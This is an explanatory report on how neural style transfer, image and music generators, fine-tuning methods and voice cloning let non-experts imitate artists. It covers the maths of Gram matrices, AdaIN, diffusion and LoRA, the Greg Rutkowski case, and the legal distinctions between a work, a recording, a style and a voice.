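# Imitating artists by machine: neural style transfer, the Jukebox music model and voice cloning as tools for non-experts

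## What the tools do and the terms needed to follow them

Since 2015, researchers and companies have built software that imitates artists. Neural style transfer keeps the content of one image and gives it the texture and colours of another. Image generators make pictures from written requests. Music generators such as Jukebox, which OpenAI released in 2020, produce songs. Voice cloning produces new speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. People with no training in art or music can use most of these tools.

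Someone who can't paint or sing might want to give a relative a holiday photograph repainted in the style of Vincent van Gogh and a birthday song in the voice of Taylor Swift.

Before 2015, getting a convincing picture in a famous painter's style or a convincing song in a star's voice meant hiring somebody. Painters in Dafen, a suburb of Shenzhen in China, have made oil replicas of masterworks, including Van Gogh's, since 1989, and a painter of that kind could work from a customer's photograph for a fee. The song was harder because it needed a songwriter, a studio and a singer who could pass for the star. When the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler for a commercial in the 1980s and she declined, it hired Ula Hedwig, one of her former backup singers (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Singing software existed, but *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) describes early systems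 that joined short segments of curated singing or modelled the voice statistically, both with audible flaws.

A user can now restyle a photograph after Van Gogh by uploading it and typing a sentence. OpenAI made its newest image model available to ChatGPT users on every tier in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and reported that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools. Its earlier image model could imitate some artists when a user typed their names, and OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that the model would refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. That refusal does not cover Van Gogh, because he is dead.

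The gift-giver would need separate tools for the song and the voice. Suno, a commercial song service, makes a complete song from a typed description, but it has refused requests that name a musician. In O'Reilly's *Beyond Imitation*, a parent who wanted a Taylor Swift-style song for a four-year-old had to ask for "Contemporary country pop with elements of indie rock and a female singer." That produces roughly the right kind of song, but without Swift's voice. A voice-conversion program could add the voice, since it makes a recording of one person sound like another while keeping the words and melody, but it would need recordings of Swift.

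### How a program learns a manner

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. If the input is a photograph, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels. Training finds good weights by repeated correction, without anyone writing rules for brushwork or phrasing. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a great many examples.

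Units in a trained network respond to particular patterns in the input, called features, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of texture. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced neural style transfer, using a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. The network's early layers preserved the pixels almost exactly, while its later layers kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the fine detail. Gatys and his colleagues therefore used the later layers to measure content, meaning what a picture shows. They measured style by which features tend to occur together, regardless of where in the picture they appear. They used these two measurements to repaint a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen in the styles of paintings by Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. They acknowledged that content and style cannot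 be completely separated. Usually no image matches both targets perfectly, so the user has to choose a balance.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent something, such as a word, a voice or an artist. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights, so artists whose recordings call for similar predictions tend to end up with similar lists. *Jukebox*, OpenAI's announcement of the Jukebox model, includes a map of what the model had learned about artists and genres. Similar ones clustered together, and Jennifer Lopez landed surprisingly close to Dolly Parton. That closeness may mean little, because flattening long lists of numbers onto a two-dimensional map distorts distances, and because an embedding holds whatever helped the model predict sound, which need not match what a critic would hear in either singer.

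Recorded music is hard to process because it contains so much data. A four-minute song at CD quality has more than 10 million time steps, with a number for each. An autoencoder is a network that makes the data manageable. One half compresses the data into a short code, and the other half rebuilds the data from that code. The network is trained to make the copy match the original closely, but some detail is permanently lost because the code is short. Jukebox composes music in codes of this kind, then turns them back into sound.

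The object-recognition network that Gatys and his colleagues borrowed takes in a picture and outputs a label, whereas a generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. Jukebox does this one code at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next code based on the codes so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same request can produce a different song each time.

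By default, such a model would produce music of any sort. Conditioning gives it extra information that steers the output. During training, the developers supplied the artist and genre with each song, so the model learned p(music | artist, genre), the probability of a stretch of music given those labels, instead of p(music), its probability across all songs. According to OpenAI, this makes the prediction less uncertain, which improves quality within any one style, and lets a user later choose the artist and genre.

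An artist's name can guide a model's output only if the training data linked that name to enough examples. If it didn't, someone can fine-tune the model, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples, such as twenty pictures by one little-known painter. Because the model has already learned a lot about how pictures look in general, a few examples can be enough to make its output more like that painter's work.

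### What every tool needs

These tools all need works to learn from, a learned representation of those works, and a control that lets the user choose what to imitate.

| Tool | Learned from | Learned representation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural style transfer | Photographs of objects | Image features | A picture in the wanted style |
| Image generator | Images and text from many sources | Links between words and appearance | A name, a description or a reference picture |
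| Jukebox | 1.2 million songs that OpenAI collected from the web | Codes for sound and an embedding for each artist | An artist's name, a genre and lyrics |
| Voice cloning | Recordings of many people | An embedding of a voice | A recording of the target person |

The imitated artist's work enters these tools at different points, which matters for any argument about consent. In neural style transfer as Gatys and his colleagues built it, the user supplies an image of *The Starry Night*, and the network need not have been trained on any of Van Gogh's paintings. A Jukebox user supplies only a singer's name, because OpenAI had already put the recordings into the training set.

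Outsiders often cannot check what a current commercial model learned from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists broad categories of training data: public information from the internet, material from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. Suno built its v6 models, released in September 2026, with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, but Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, found no information from Suno about which catalogues it had used or how much of them.

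### Four measures of skill

A "low-skill" tool may be easy to use in one respect and hard in another, so this report considers four measures separately: what the user supplies, what the user must know, how long the result takes, and what it costs.

Jukebox is easy for non-experts to use by some measures and hard by others. Anyone can supply an artist's name and some lyrics, and OpenAI released the model for free. But *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* (Zhu, Baca and colleagues, 2023) lists the programming language Python as the way to use it, and users had to find a computer able to run it. OpenAI said that one minute of music took about nine hours to render.

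Suno does far better on all four. It advertises its app with the phrase "no instruments needed", and users can request a song with an ordinary sentence or a hummed tune. According to Suno's *What type of plan do I have?*, the free plan gives 50 credits a day, enough for 10 songs. The two paid plans give 2,500 and 10,000 credits a month, enough for 500 and 2,000 songs at the same rate. Only subscribers can use the flagship model, and everyone else gets a smaller one (Shulman, 2026, *Introducing v6*).

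The knowledge a user needs is the hardest of the four to determine, because choosing what to supply may itself take knowledge. Zhu and colleagues sort music tools by whether the user supplies settings such as tempo or key, a text description, or an image or video. A person who has never heard of a musical key can still describe a mood. But blocking an artist's name raises the skill needed to use a tool, at least a little. The parent who could not type "Taylor Swift" had to know that "country pop" and "indie rock" described her sound.

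### A work, a recording, a style and a voice

People who complain that a machine has copied an artist may mean any of four things, which the law treats differently.

- A work is a particular painting or song, and its owner usually invokes copyright.
- A recording is one captured performance, and its owner usually invokes a separate copyright, which in the United States covers the actual sounds and leaves others free to record a close imitation.
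- A style is the set of features that recur across an artist's works and make them recognisable; copyright does not protect it as such, so artists who object usually invoke copyright in the individual works that a company used for training.
- A voice is the sound of a particular person, who usually invokes the right of publicity, a right under many US state laws to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness and often voice.

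The Midler commercial shows the difference between a song, a recording and a voice. The song was "Do You Wanna Dance", which Bobby Freeman wrote and first recorded in 1958 and which Midler recorded in 1972. Young & Rubicam had Freeman's permission to use the song, and Hedwig sang a new version, so the agency did not need Midler's recording. A Los Angeles jury awarded Midler $400,000 in 1989 for the use of her voice, the Los Angeles Times reported. The award was possible because a federal appeals court had taken up her claim the year before under California common law, as a misappropriation of her persona, according to WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (2007).

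The birthday song looks much like that commercial, except that there is no client. If its words and tune are new, it reproduces no existing work or recording, and the dispute would be about Swift's voice. The repainted photograph raises a question of style, a word with more than one meaning here. Sellers of painted reproductions use "after" for an imitation of one known work and "style of" for a later person's interpretation of an artist's manner. A photograph repainted from *The Starry Night* alone falls somewhere between the two, since it takes on the swirls and colours of that one painting and nothing from Van Gogh's other work. The same is true of a portrait of OpenAI's Sam Altman "in the style of" Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, shown in Engadget's *ChatGPT image generation is now faster and better at following tweaks*.

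A singer's style and voice also overlap. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes two sources at the same pitch and volume, is part of the voice, but a habit of sliding up to a note could count as style or voice. Dhariwal and colleagues used one artist label to steer both musical and vocal style, so a Jukebox user who asks for a singer's style tends to get some of the singer's voice too.

### What people mean by "democratisation"

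Companies that sell or release these tools often say they are democratising art. Stability AI announced its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a model that "will empower billions of people to create stunning art within seconds." In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) cite that line as an example of democratisation in the sense of wider use. They distinguish this from wider participation in developing AI, a wider share of the profits, and a wider say in how AI is governed. They suggest the plainer phrase "broad accessibility" for people who mean only that a tool is available to everyone.

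Researchers also tend to use "democratisation" to mean wider use. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of papers on language processing and machine learning, found that the main goals of democratisation were access and use, particularly without expertise. Among the papers that took democratisation as a theme, 75% gave no goal for it and 59% did not explain how it would happen.

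The birthday song illustrates the difference between wider use, income and control. Use is wider because the gift-giver can now make the song. Income concerns whether the musicians whose recordings trained the model earn anything from it, and control concerns whether they could have refused. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, writes that the company began from the belief that "more people should be able to experience the joy of making music." He also promises products built around individual artists, who could opt in and be paid, but these were still in development in September 2026. According to Constantin, the labels get paid from the launch, but the artists must wait for a product that does not yet exist.

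Access to a tool can spread even after its developer decides to restrict it. Seger and colleagues recount that Google Research published a technique for cloning styles in generated art but withheld the code, citing the risk that people would use it to mislead viewers. Within 11 days, one person had rebuilt the technique for Stable Diffusion and released it publicly. More people could then clone a painter's style, and painters had no more say over this than before.

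## Repainting a photograph in a given style

In 2015, someone with a powerful enough computer could turn a holiday photograph into something like *The Starry Night*. The method that Gatys and colleagues introduced uses three images: the photograph, the painting, and a trial image that starts as random pixels. A program runs all three through an object-recognition network and compares the features the network detects. It then adjusts the trial image's pixels until the image resembles the photograph in content and the painting in style.

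The procedure resembles training, except that the network's weights never change and the program corrects the picture instead.

### Measuring content and style

Gatys and colleagues used a network called VGG. Each of its 16 main layers is a bank of filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers for how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. The output of a layer with N features and M positions is therefore a table, F, with N rows and M columns. The entry Fᵢⱼ is the strength of feature i at position j.

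To measure content, the program takes one deep layer, the tenth, and compares the trial image's table F with the photograph's table P:

content loss = ½ Σ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

A loss is a number that shrinks as a match improves and reaches zero when the match is perfect. This one compares the tables position by position, so a church tower in the wrong place raises it. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later version of the paper, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge showed that the choice of layer visibly changes the result. Matching content at the fourth layer made the painting's texture look laid over the photograph, while matching it at the tenth changed the photograph's own edges and colours to suit the painting.

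To measure style, the program throws the positions away. It computes a Gram matrix, a table with one row and one column for every feature:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

For each pair of features, the program multiplies their strengths at each position in the image and adds up the products. The total is large when the two features tend to be strong in the same places. For example, if the yellow parts of a painting are usually also curved, the total for yellow and curves will be large.

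The program then compares the trial image's Gram matrix, G, with the painting's, A:

E = (1/(4N²M²)) Σ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

Gatys and colleagues calculated E, the difference in style, at five layers of the network, from the first to the thirteenth, and averaged the results to get the style loss. The early layers account for colour and fine texture. The deeper layers respond to larger shapes, and including them gave smoother pictures.

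The last step is to combine the two measurements:

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss

The user picks α and β. When α was a ten-thousandth of β, Gatys and colleagues got a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left. When α was a tenth of β, they got a clear photograph with only a little of the painting's style. These ratios look lopsided partly because the formula for E, unlike the one for content loss, divides by a large number.

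At each step, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total loss, then adjusts all the pixels to lower it. A few hundred steps usually produce a satisfactory picture. Because the trial image starts as random noise, a second run produces a slightly different picture.

### Why composition gets lost

To see what the Gram matrix keeps, suppose a layer has only two features, yellow and curved strokes, and the image has only four positions.

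| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial image, yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trial image, curves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Painting, yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Painting, curves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the trial image, yellow multiplied by itself gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and curves multiplied by themselves also give 2. Yellow multiplied by curves gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. So G = [2, 1; 1, 2], with the semicolon separating the rows. In the painting the two features always coincide, so A = [2, 2; 2, 2].

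The matrices differ by 1 in two entries, so the squared differences add up to 2. With N = 2 and M = 4, the divisor is 4 × 4 × 16 = 256, which makes E = 2/256, or about 0.008. The trial image has as much yellow and as many curves as the painting, but too few of its curves are yellow.

Reversing the order of the positions in the trial image changes yellow to (0, 1, 0, 1) and curves to (1, 0, 0, 1). The products are the same numbers in a different order, so they add up to the same totals, and G and E don't change. Nor would any other shuffle change them, as long as both features move together. But if the photograph had the original arrangement, the reversal would raise the content loss from 0 to 2.

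The program could bring E down to zero by moving the trial image's second curve from position 4 to position 3, where there is already some yellow. The trial image would then have yellow curves at positions 1 and 3, while the painting has them at 1 and 2. By this measure the styles would match perfectly, even though the compositions would differ.

This is why the method captures texture and colour but not composition or subject. Someone who loves Edward Hopper for his lone figures in lit rooms would get Hopper's greens and flat paint, but would have no reason to expect a figure or a room. Gatys and colleagues admit that style may well include composition and choice of subject, along with brushstrokes, colours and dominant shapes.

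Some spatial arrangement survives because a deep feature responds to a fairly large patch of the image, so it can capture a star and its halo together. Gatys and colleagues concede that nobody can render a picture in the style of *The Starry Night* without shapes that resemble the stars.

The Gram matrix also describes only one painting. *MegaStyle* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses several of Van Gogh's works to illustrate that his style varies noticeably even within a single period. A photograph repainted after *The Starry Night* may therefore look nothing like his other paintings.

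### From an hour to a tenth of a second

With the original method, Gatys and colleagues needed up to an hour on a professional graphics processor to make one picture of about 512 × 512 pixels. That picture would be less than two inches wide if printed at the common density of 300 dots per inch. The time grew with the number of pixels, and the researchers thought resolution was probably the method's worst limitation.

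The earlier method was slow because it started afresh with every photograph. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016) avoided this by training a second network in advance to repaint a photograph in a single pass. During training, the program used VGG to calculate the same content and style losses for each output, then adjusted the second network's weights to reduce them. Training used about 80,000 photographs and took roughly four hours for each painting.

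Once trained, the fast network could restyle a 512 × 512 pixel photograph in 0.05 seconds, while 500 steps of the original method took 54.85 seconds on the same graphics card. It could process 20 frames a second, enough for video. The quality was slightly lower, with a total loss about equal to that of the original method after 50 to 100 steps. The bigger drawback was that the network needed another four hours of training to imitate the style of a new painting.

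Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, removed that restriction. Their program runs the photograph and the painting through the first layers of VGG, adjusts the photograph's features to resemble the painting's, and passes the result to a decoder, a network that turns features back into pixels. The adjustment, adaptive instance normalisation or AdaIN, handles one feature at a time:

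AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is the feature's strength across the photograph, y is its strength across the painting, μ is the mean, and σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The formula replaces the feature's mean and standard deviation in the photograph with those from the painting.

Suppose a brushstroke feature has strengths (1, 0, 1, 0) in the photograph, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the painting it has strengths (2, 6, 6, 2), with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. AdaIN rescales the photograph's strengths to the painting's mean and standard deviation, which gives (6, 2, 6, 2). The brushstrokes are now as strong as the painting's, but they are strongest where the photograph already had the feature.

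AdaIN discards more information than the Gram matrix does, because it ignores which features occur together. In the yellow-and-curves example, both features have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 in the trial image and in the painting, so AdaIN would change nothing. This probably matters less in practice, since a real layer has hundreds of features and some of them already represent combinations. Huang and Belongie found that training the decoder with Gram matrices gave similar results.

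Huang and Belongie's program took 0.098 seconds to restyle a 512 × 512 picture, including the time to process a painting it had not been given before. In the same comparison, the original method took 46.79 seconds and a network limited to one style took 0.038. Users could also set the strength of the effect with a number from 0 to 1, or blend the styles of several paintings. Huang and Belongie concede that their pictures were sometimes slightly worse than those of the slower or single-style methods, and they describe a trade-off between speed, flexibility and quality.

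The decoder was trained on about 80,000 paintings, mostly from the online collection WikiArt, and a similar number of photographs. The user could choose a painting outside that set, but training the decoder still required other artists' work, which the 2015 method did not.

### Prisma and the phone apps

Most people who tried neural style transfer probably used it through Prisma, a phone app by the small Russian company Prisma Labs. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in *The Technology Behind the Viral Prisma Photo App* (2016), traced the app to the research by Gatys and colleagues. Users took a photograph or picked one from their phone, as PetaPixel's *Prisma Gives Your Photos the Look of Famous Paintings* (2016) described, and could then give it the look of a Munch or a Lichtenstein. A rival app, Artisto, did the same for video, according to WGBH's *These apps' creations sure look like masterworks but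 is it art* (2016).

VentureBeat reported in *Prisma now lets Android users turn their photos into works of art* that Prisma reached the iPhone on 11 June 2016 and had more than 10 million downloads before its Android release. Prisma Labs had briefly tested the Android version to prepare its servers, so the repainting evidently happened on the company's computers and a cheap phone was good enough. By the end of the year the free app had 85 million downloads, and Apple and Google had each named it app of the year, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *App of the year Prisma adds community features* (2016). The same article mentions a new feature meant to get people to use the app more consistently, so some users may have tried it a few times and stopped.

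### What people use in 2025 and 2026

People who just want a restyled photograph now usually use a general image editor instead of these methods. The editor takes a photograph and a typed instruction. The number of images people make each week with OpenAI's tools has risen to 4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), though that figure covers images of every kind. Google offers a similar editor, Google Pics. An upgrade in November 2026 made it less likely to change things the user had not mentioned, according to Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026). This matters to anyone who wants to change the brushwork but keep the same face.

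People who want more control can use models that run on their own computers. Many of these are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. For example, in *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) repainted photographs with FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model from Black Forest Labs. For each of twelve styles, such as impressionist or pop art, they added a small adapter from a public collection. An adapter is a set of extra weights fine-tuned on examples of one style.

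Other methods start from two pictures, as Gatys and colleagues did. In *QwenStyle*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit to accept a photograph together with a style image. StyleID works inside a diffusion model's attention layers. Kulkarni (2026), in *Scheduled Style Injection*, calls it the leading method that needs no extra training. For each patch of the picture, an attention layer computes a query, compares it with the keys of all the patches, and mixes in the values of the patches whose keys match best. StyleID combines queries based on the photograph with keys and values from the painting, so each part of the photograph takes its texture from similar parts of the painting.

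StyleID has a setting, γ, that does the job α and β did in 2015:

blended query = γ × photograph's query + (1 − γ) × stylised query

Raising γ from 0 towards 1 preserves more of the photograph and brings in less of the painting. The default is 0.75. Kulkarni got better pictures by starting with a high γ and lowering it as the noise cleared, because the early steps set the layout and the later ones set the detail. Over 800 pairings of photographs and paintings, this cut a combined error score by about 6%, from 28.80 to 26.98, but adding more style still means keeping less of the photograph.

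### Where the pictures go wrong

The fast networks of 2016 preserved some parts of a photograph better than others. In a beach scene by Johnson and colleagues, the people were easy to recognise but the background was badly warped. In a picture of a cat, the face was preserved but not the body. Johnson and colleagues suggest that VGG has features for people and animals because its training photographs contained so many of them, and that a network that preserves VGG's features will therefore preserve those subjects best. A photograph of scenery would have been badly distorted.

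*HAM* (2026) reports that current diffusion methods often fail to capture a complex style or to preserve the identity of the people in the user's photograph. A portrait makes a poor present if its subject is no longer recognizable, even when the style is rendered well.

Another common fault is content leakage, in which objects from the painting turn up in the photograph. *TRACE* (2026) attributes it to the way a model's features for a style image mix colour and texture with objects and layout. Huang and Belongie saw the same problem in 2017 when they tried joining the two images' features instead of using AdaIN, and the outlines of the painting's objects were visible in the result. Gao and colleagues blame the training, because many methods learn a style by reconstructing the same image that supplies it, and nothing in that task separates style from subject. To fix this, they generated 1.4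 million pictures in sets that share a style but show different things, and trained on pairs from the same set. Leaked objects could also matter legally, since they bear on whether the result is a derivative work of the painting.

Style transfer sometimes carries over too little of the style. Gao and colleagues examined a collection of images from earlier methods and found that most had only the basic colours of the style image. Some had halos, broken outlines or colours that bled across edges.

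Typed instructions such as "Make it look like Van Gogh" are ambiguous because they don't specify which of his styles to use. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) criticises text-driven editors for this ambiguity and for giving users little control over the strength of the effect. Supplying a reference image doesn't entirely solve the problem. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), FLUX.1 Kontext misses fine details of the image's style, probably because its developers trained it mainly for editing. That paper promotes a competing method, so its comparison deserves some caution.

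These failures are hard to measure. Lokesh and colleagues collected 878 human ratings of restyled pictures and checked whether automatic scores agreed with them. On the main set of 728, the correlation for the Gram-matrix loss was 0.041, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The ratings were rough, since they came from three members of the research team with no formal art training, and only one person rated each picture. The best automatic scorer in the study, a very large model, reached only 0.327. The study is therefore decent evidence against using Gram matrices to grade pictures, but weaker evidence about how well they work for making them.

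### What it takes to use them

| | Original method, 2015 | Prisma, from 2016 | ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies | A photograph and any painting | A photograph and a choice from a menu | A photograph and an instruction |
| User must know | How to run research code and balance α against β | How to use a phone | How to describe the wanted style |
| Wait | Up to an hour | Seconds, as advertised | From about six seconds |
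| Cost | Public code, but a powerful graphics card | Free, later with paid extras | Available on every ChatGPT tier |

OpenAI gives the six-second figure for the fastest, low-quality setting of the version it sells to software developers. That is still about sixty times as long as Huang and Belongie's program needed for a small picture in 2017. Speed stopped being the obstacle years ago, and users now wait a little longer for a tool that can do far more than repaint.

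Prisma was the easiest of these tools to use but offered the least choice. Prisma Labs later advertised more than 500 styles, but users still couldn't choose a painter who wasn't on the menu. The 2015 method accepted any painting, and a user who could get the code running did not need to know the painter's name or any art vocabulary. Tools that take typed instructions require no technical knowledge, but the user's art vocabulary matters. The easiest way to specify a style is to type an artist's name, though this is more contentious for a living artist than for Van Gogh.

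## Asking an image generator for a living artist's style

Someone who wants a picture in a working illustrator's style can type the illustrator's name, describe a scene and wait a few seconds. Unlike the style-transfer methods of 2015, the generator needs no picture from the user, because it has already learned from captioned pictures that may well include the illustrator's.

### From noise to a picture

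Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a captioned picture and mixes it with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a runs from 1, which leaves the picture clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise the program added.

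Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise at that point is −1, and a is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can recover the original value by computing (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network's first prediction implies only a vague blur, so the program removes a little of the predicted noise and runs the network again. After a few dozen rounds, a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, runs this process on an autoencoder's compressed codes. A 512 × 512-pixel picture then takes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, so a home graphics card can handle it.

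The request steers every round. A text encoder turns its words into embeddings, and attention layers mix the best-matching words into each patch of the picture. Most diffusion generators also exaggerate the effect of the words. They predict the noise with the request and without it, then stretch the difference:

prediction = without + s × (with − without)

If a predicted value is 0.20 without the request and 0.24 with it, and s is 7.5, the program uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. So a name that shifts the prediction slightly can change the picture a great deal.

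Some generators work differently. OpenAI describes the image model it put into ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, much as Jukebox produces music.

### How a name becomes a control

If thousands of pictures captioned with one painter's name show glowing mist and small armoured figures, the name helps the network predict the noise, and training strengthens the link between the name and those features. The network learns whatever recurs in those pictures, including subject and composition, which a Gram matrix discards. A request for Edward Hopper's style can therefore produce a lone figure and a lit room as well as his greens.

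In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Stable Diffusion for paintings in the style of two artists at once, without naming a subject. Most of the pictures showed women, whom the chosen artists often painted. Subject and style can therefore be hard to separate. When the researchers asked for dogs, which few of the artists had painted much, the model tended to preserve the styles of artists with varied subjects better.

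Signatures also recur across an artist's works. May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' names on fake New Yorker cartoons. One, showing Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among the clouds, had Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the corner.

### The case of Greg Rutkowski

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes in a classical style and has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million of the model's images and prompts. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer. MIT Technology Review published these counts in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy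 about it* (2022).

The article gives several reasons for his popularity. He was prolific, and many of his pictures were online in good quality. He had added English descriptions to his uploads for screen-reader users, which gave the model clean text to associate with the pictures. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had also offered his name as an example prompt. According to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), his name had become shorthand for a high-quality image. Many users probably added it the way they might add "detailed", so the 93,000 prompts shouldn't be counted as 93,000 people who wanted a picture in Rutkowski's style.

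At first, Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found pictures that had it attached but weren't his work. He worried that within a year he would be unable to find his own work online. He did not blame the users and said that for them it was "a cool experiment", but he thought the practice was starting to threaten artists' careers.

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, prompts naming Greg Rutkowski stopped reproducing his style. "What did you do to greg," one user asked. Many users assumed that the company had deleted his pictures from the training data, but Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists". He blamed a change of text encoder. The first version used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings.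 The second used an open equivalent trained on public data compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

Somepalli and colleagues give a different account. They found Rutkowski's style in pictures from version 1.4 but not in those from version 2.1, and they cite a report by the news site Decrypt that his work had been excluded from the later model's training data. Their test can't show which account is right, because the score would be low either if his pictures had been removed or if the model hadn't learned to link his name to his style. Mostaque had a legal reason to deny that he was responding to artists' complaints, but his explanation also accounts for why celebrities became harder to generate in the same release. If he was right,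 a model can fail to imitate a named artist even when it was trained on the artist's pictures, so a poor imitation doesn't prove that a company left the work out.

Mostaque added that anyone who wanted the artists back could fine-tune the model. The Decrypt report says that AI artists did bring Rutkowski back.

### Adding a style that the name does not reach

Three methods of adding a style became common around Stable Diffusion. They differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

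Textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a new word to an image generator's vocabulary without changing the network. The user supplies a few pictures, and the program creates a placeholder word with its own embedding, which is 768 numbers in the first version of Stable Diffusion. The program adds noise to the pictures, has the network predict that noise given a caption such as "a painting in the style of" the placeholder, and adjusts only the embedding. The new word can only represent what the network can already draw, so an unusual style may come out as the most similar style the network can produce.

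DreamBooth, which Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google introduced the same year, links a rare word to a few pictures by adjusting all of the network's weights, about 860 million in Stable Diffusion. Ruiz and colleagues designed it for subjects, such as a particular dog, but it can also learn a style. With so many weights and so few pictures, the network may start to reproduce the examples or get worse at making other pictures. DreamBooth counters the second problem by also training on ordinary pictures that the model made before the retraining.

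LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains an adapter and keeps the original weights. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021 for language models. If a layer's weights form a table W, the adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. If B is 768 × 4 and A is 4 × 768, they hold 3,072 numbers each. Multiplying them gives a full 768 × 768 table of changes, but training has to find only 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many. The narrow width, 4 in this case, is the rank. It limits the changes to combinations of four patterns, which is often enough for a style, since a style tends to shift many pictures in similar ways.

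| | Textual inversion | DreamBooth | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers trained, first Stable Diffusion | 768 | About 860 million | About 800,000 at rank 4 |
| Pictures | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | Commonly ten to a few dozen |
| Computing | About two hours on data-centre cards | About 15 minutes on one data-centre card | A good home graphics card |

A LoRA of this size fits into a file of a few megabytes, so one person can train it and thousands can download it without needing the artist's pictures or knowing how to train a model. *DiffSim* (2024) mentions two tools that skip this training, IP-Adapter and InstantStyle, which take a representation of the style directly from a reference image.

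Fine-tuning does not always succeed. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) trained LoRAs for the model FLUX.1-dev on several artists and checked how often an automatic score ranked the intended artist first among 89. It did so for 97% of the pictures meant to imitate the Japanese printmaker Sharaku. Fine-tuning raised the figure from zero to only 27% for Monet and to 8% for Hokusai. Some of these low results may be due to the score rather than the fine-tuning.

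### How close the imitations come

Untrained people are poor judges of style. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 untrained volunteers a picture and asked which of four others was by the same artist, and the volunteers did worse than most of the automatic methods in the study. Researchers therefore tend to compare image embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

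*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on imitating living artists. The researchers chose 70 living artists who publish or sell work online and who each had more than 100 images in the training data. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "Artwork from" each artist, then used CLIP to match each image to one of 73 labels (the 70 names and three generic descriptions). Over ten rounds, CLIP picked the right artist 81.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for 70 made-up names and 1.4% for guessing.

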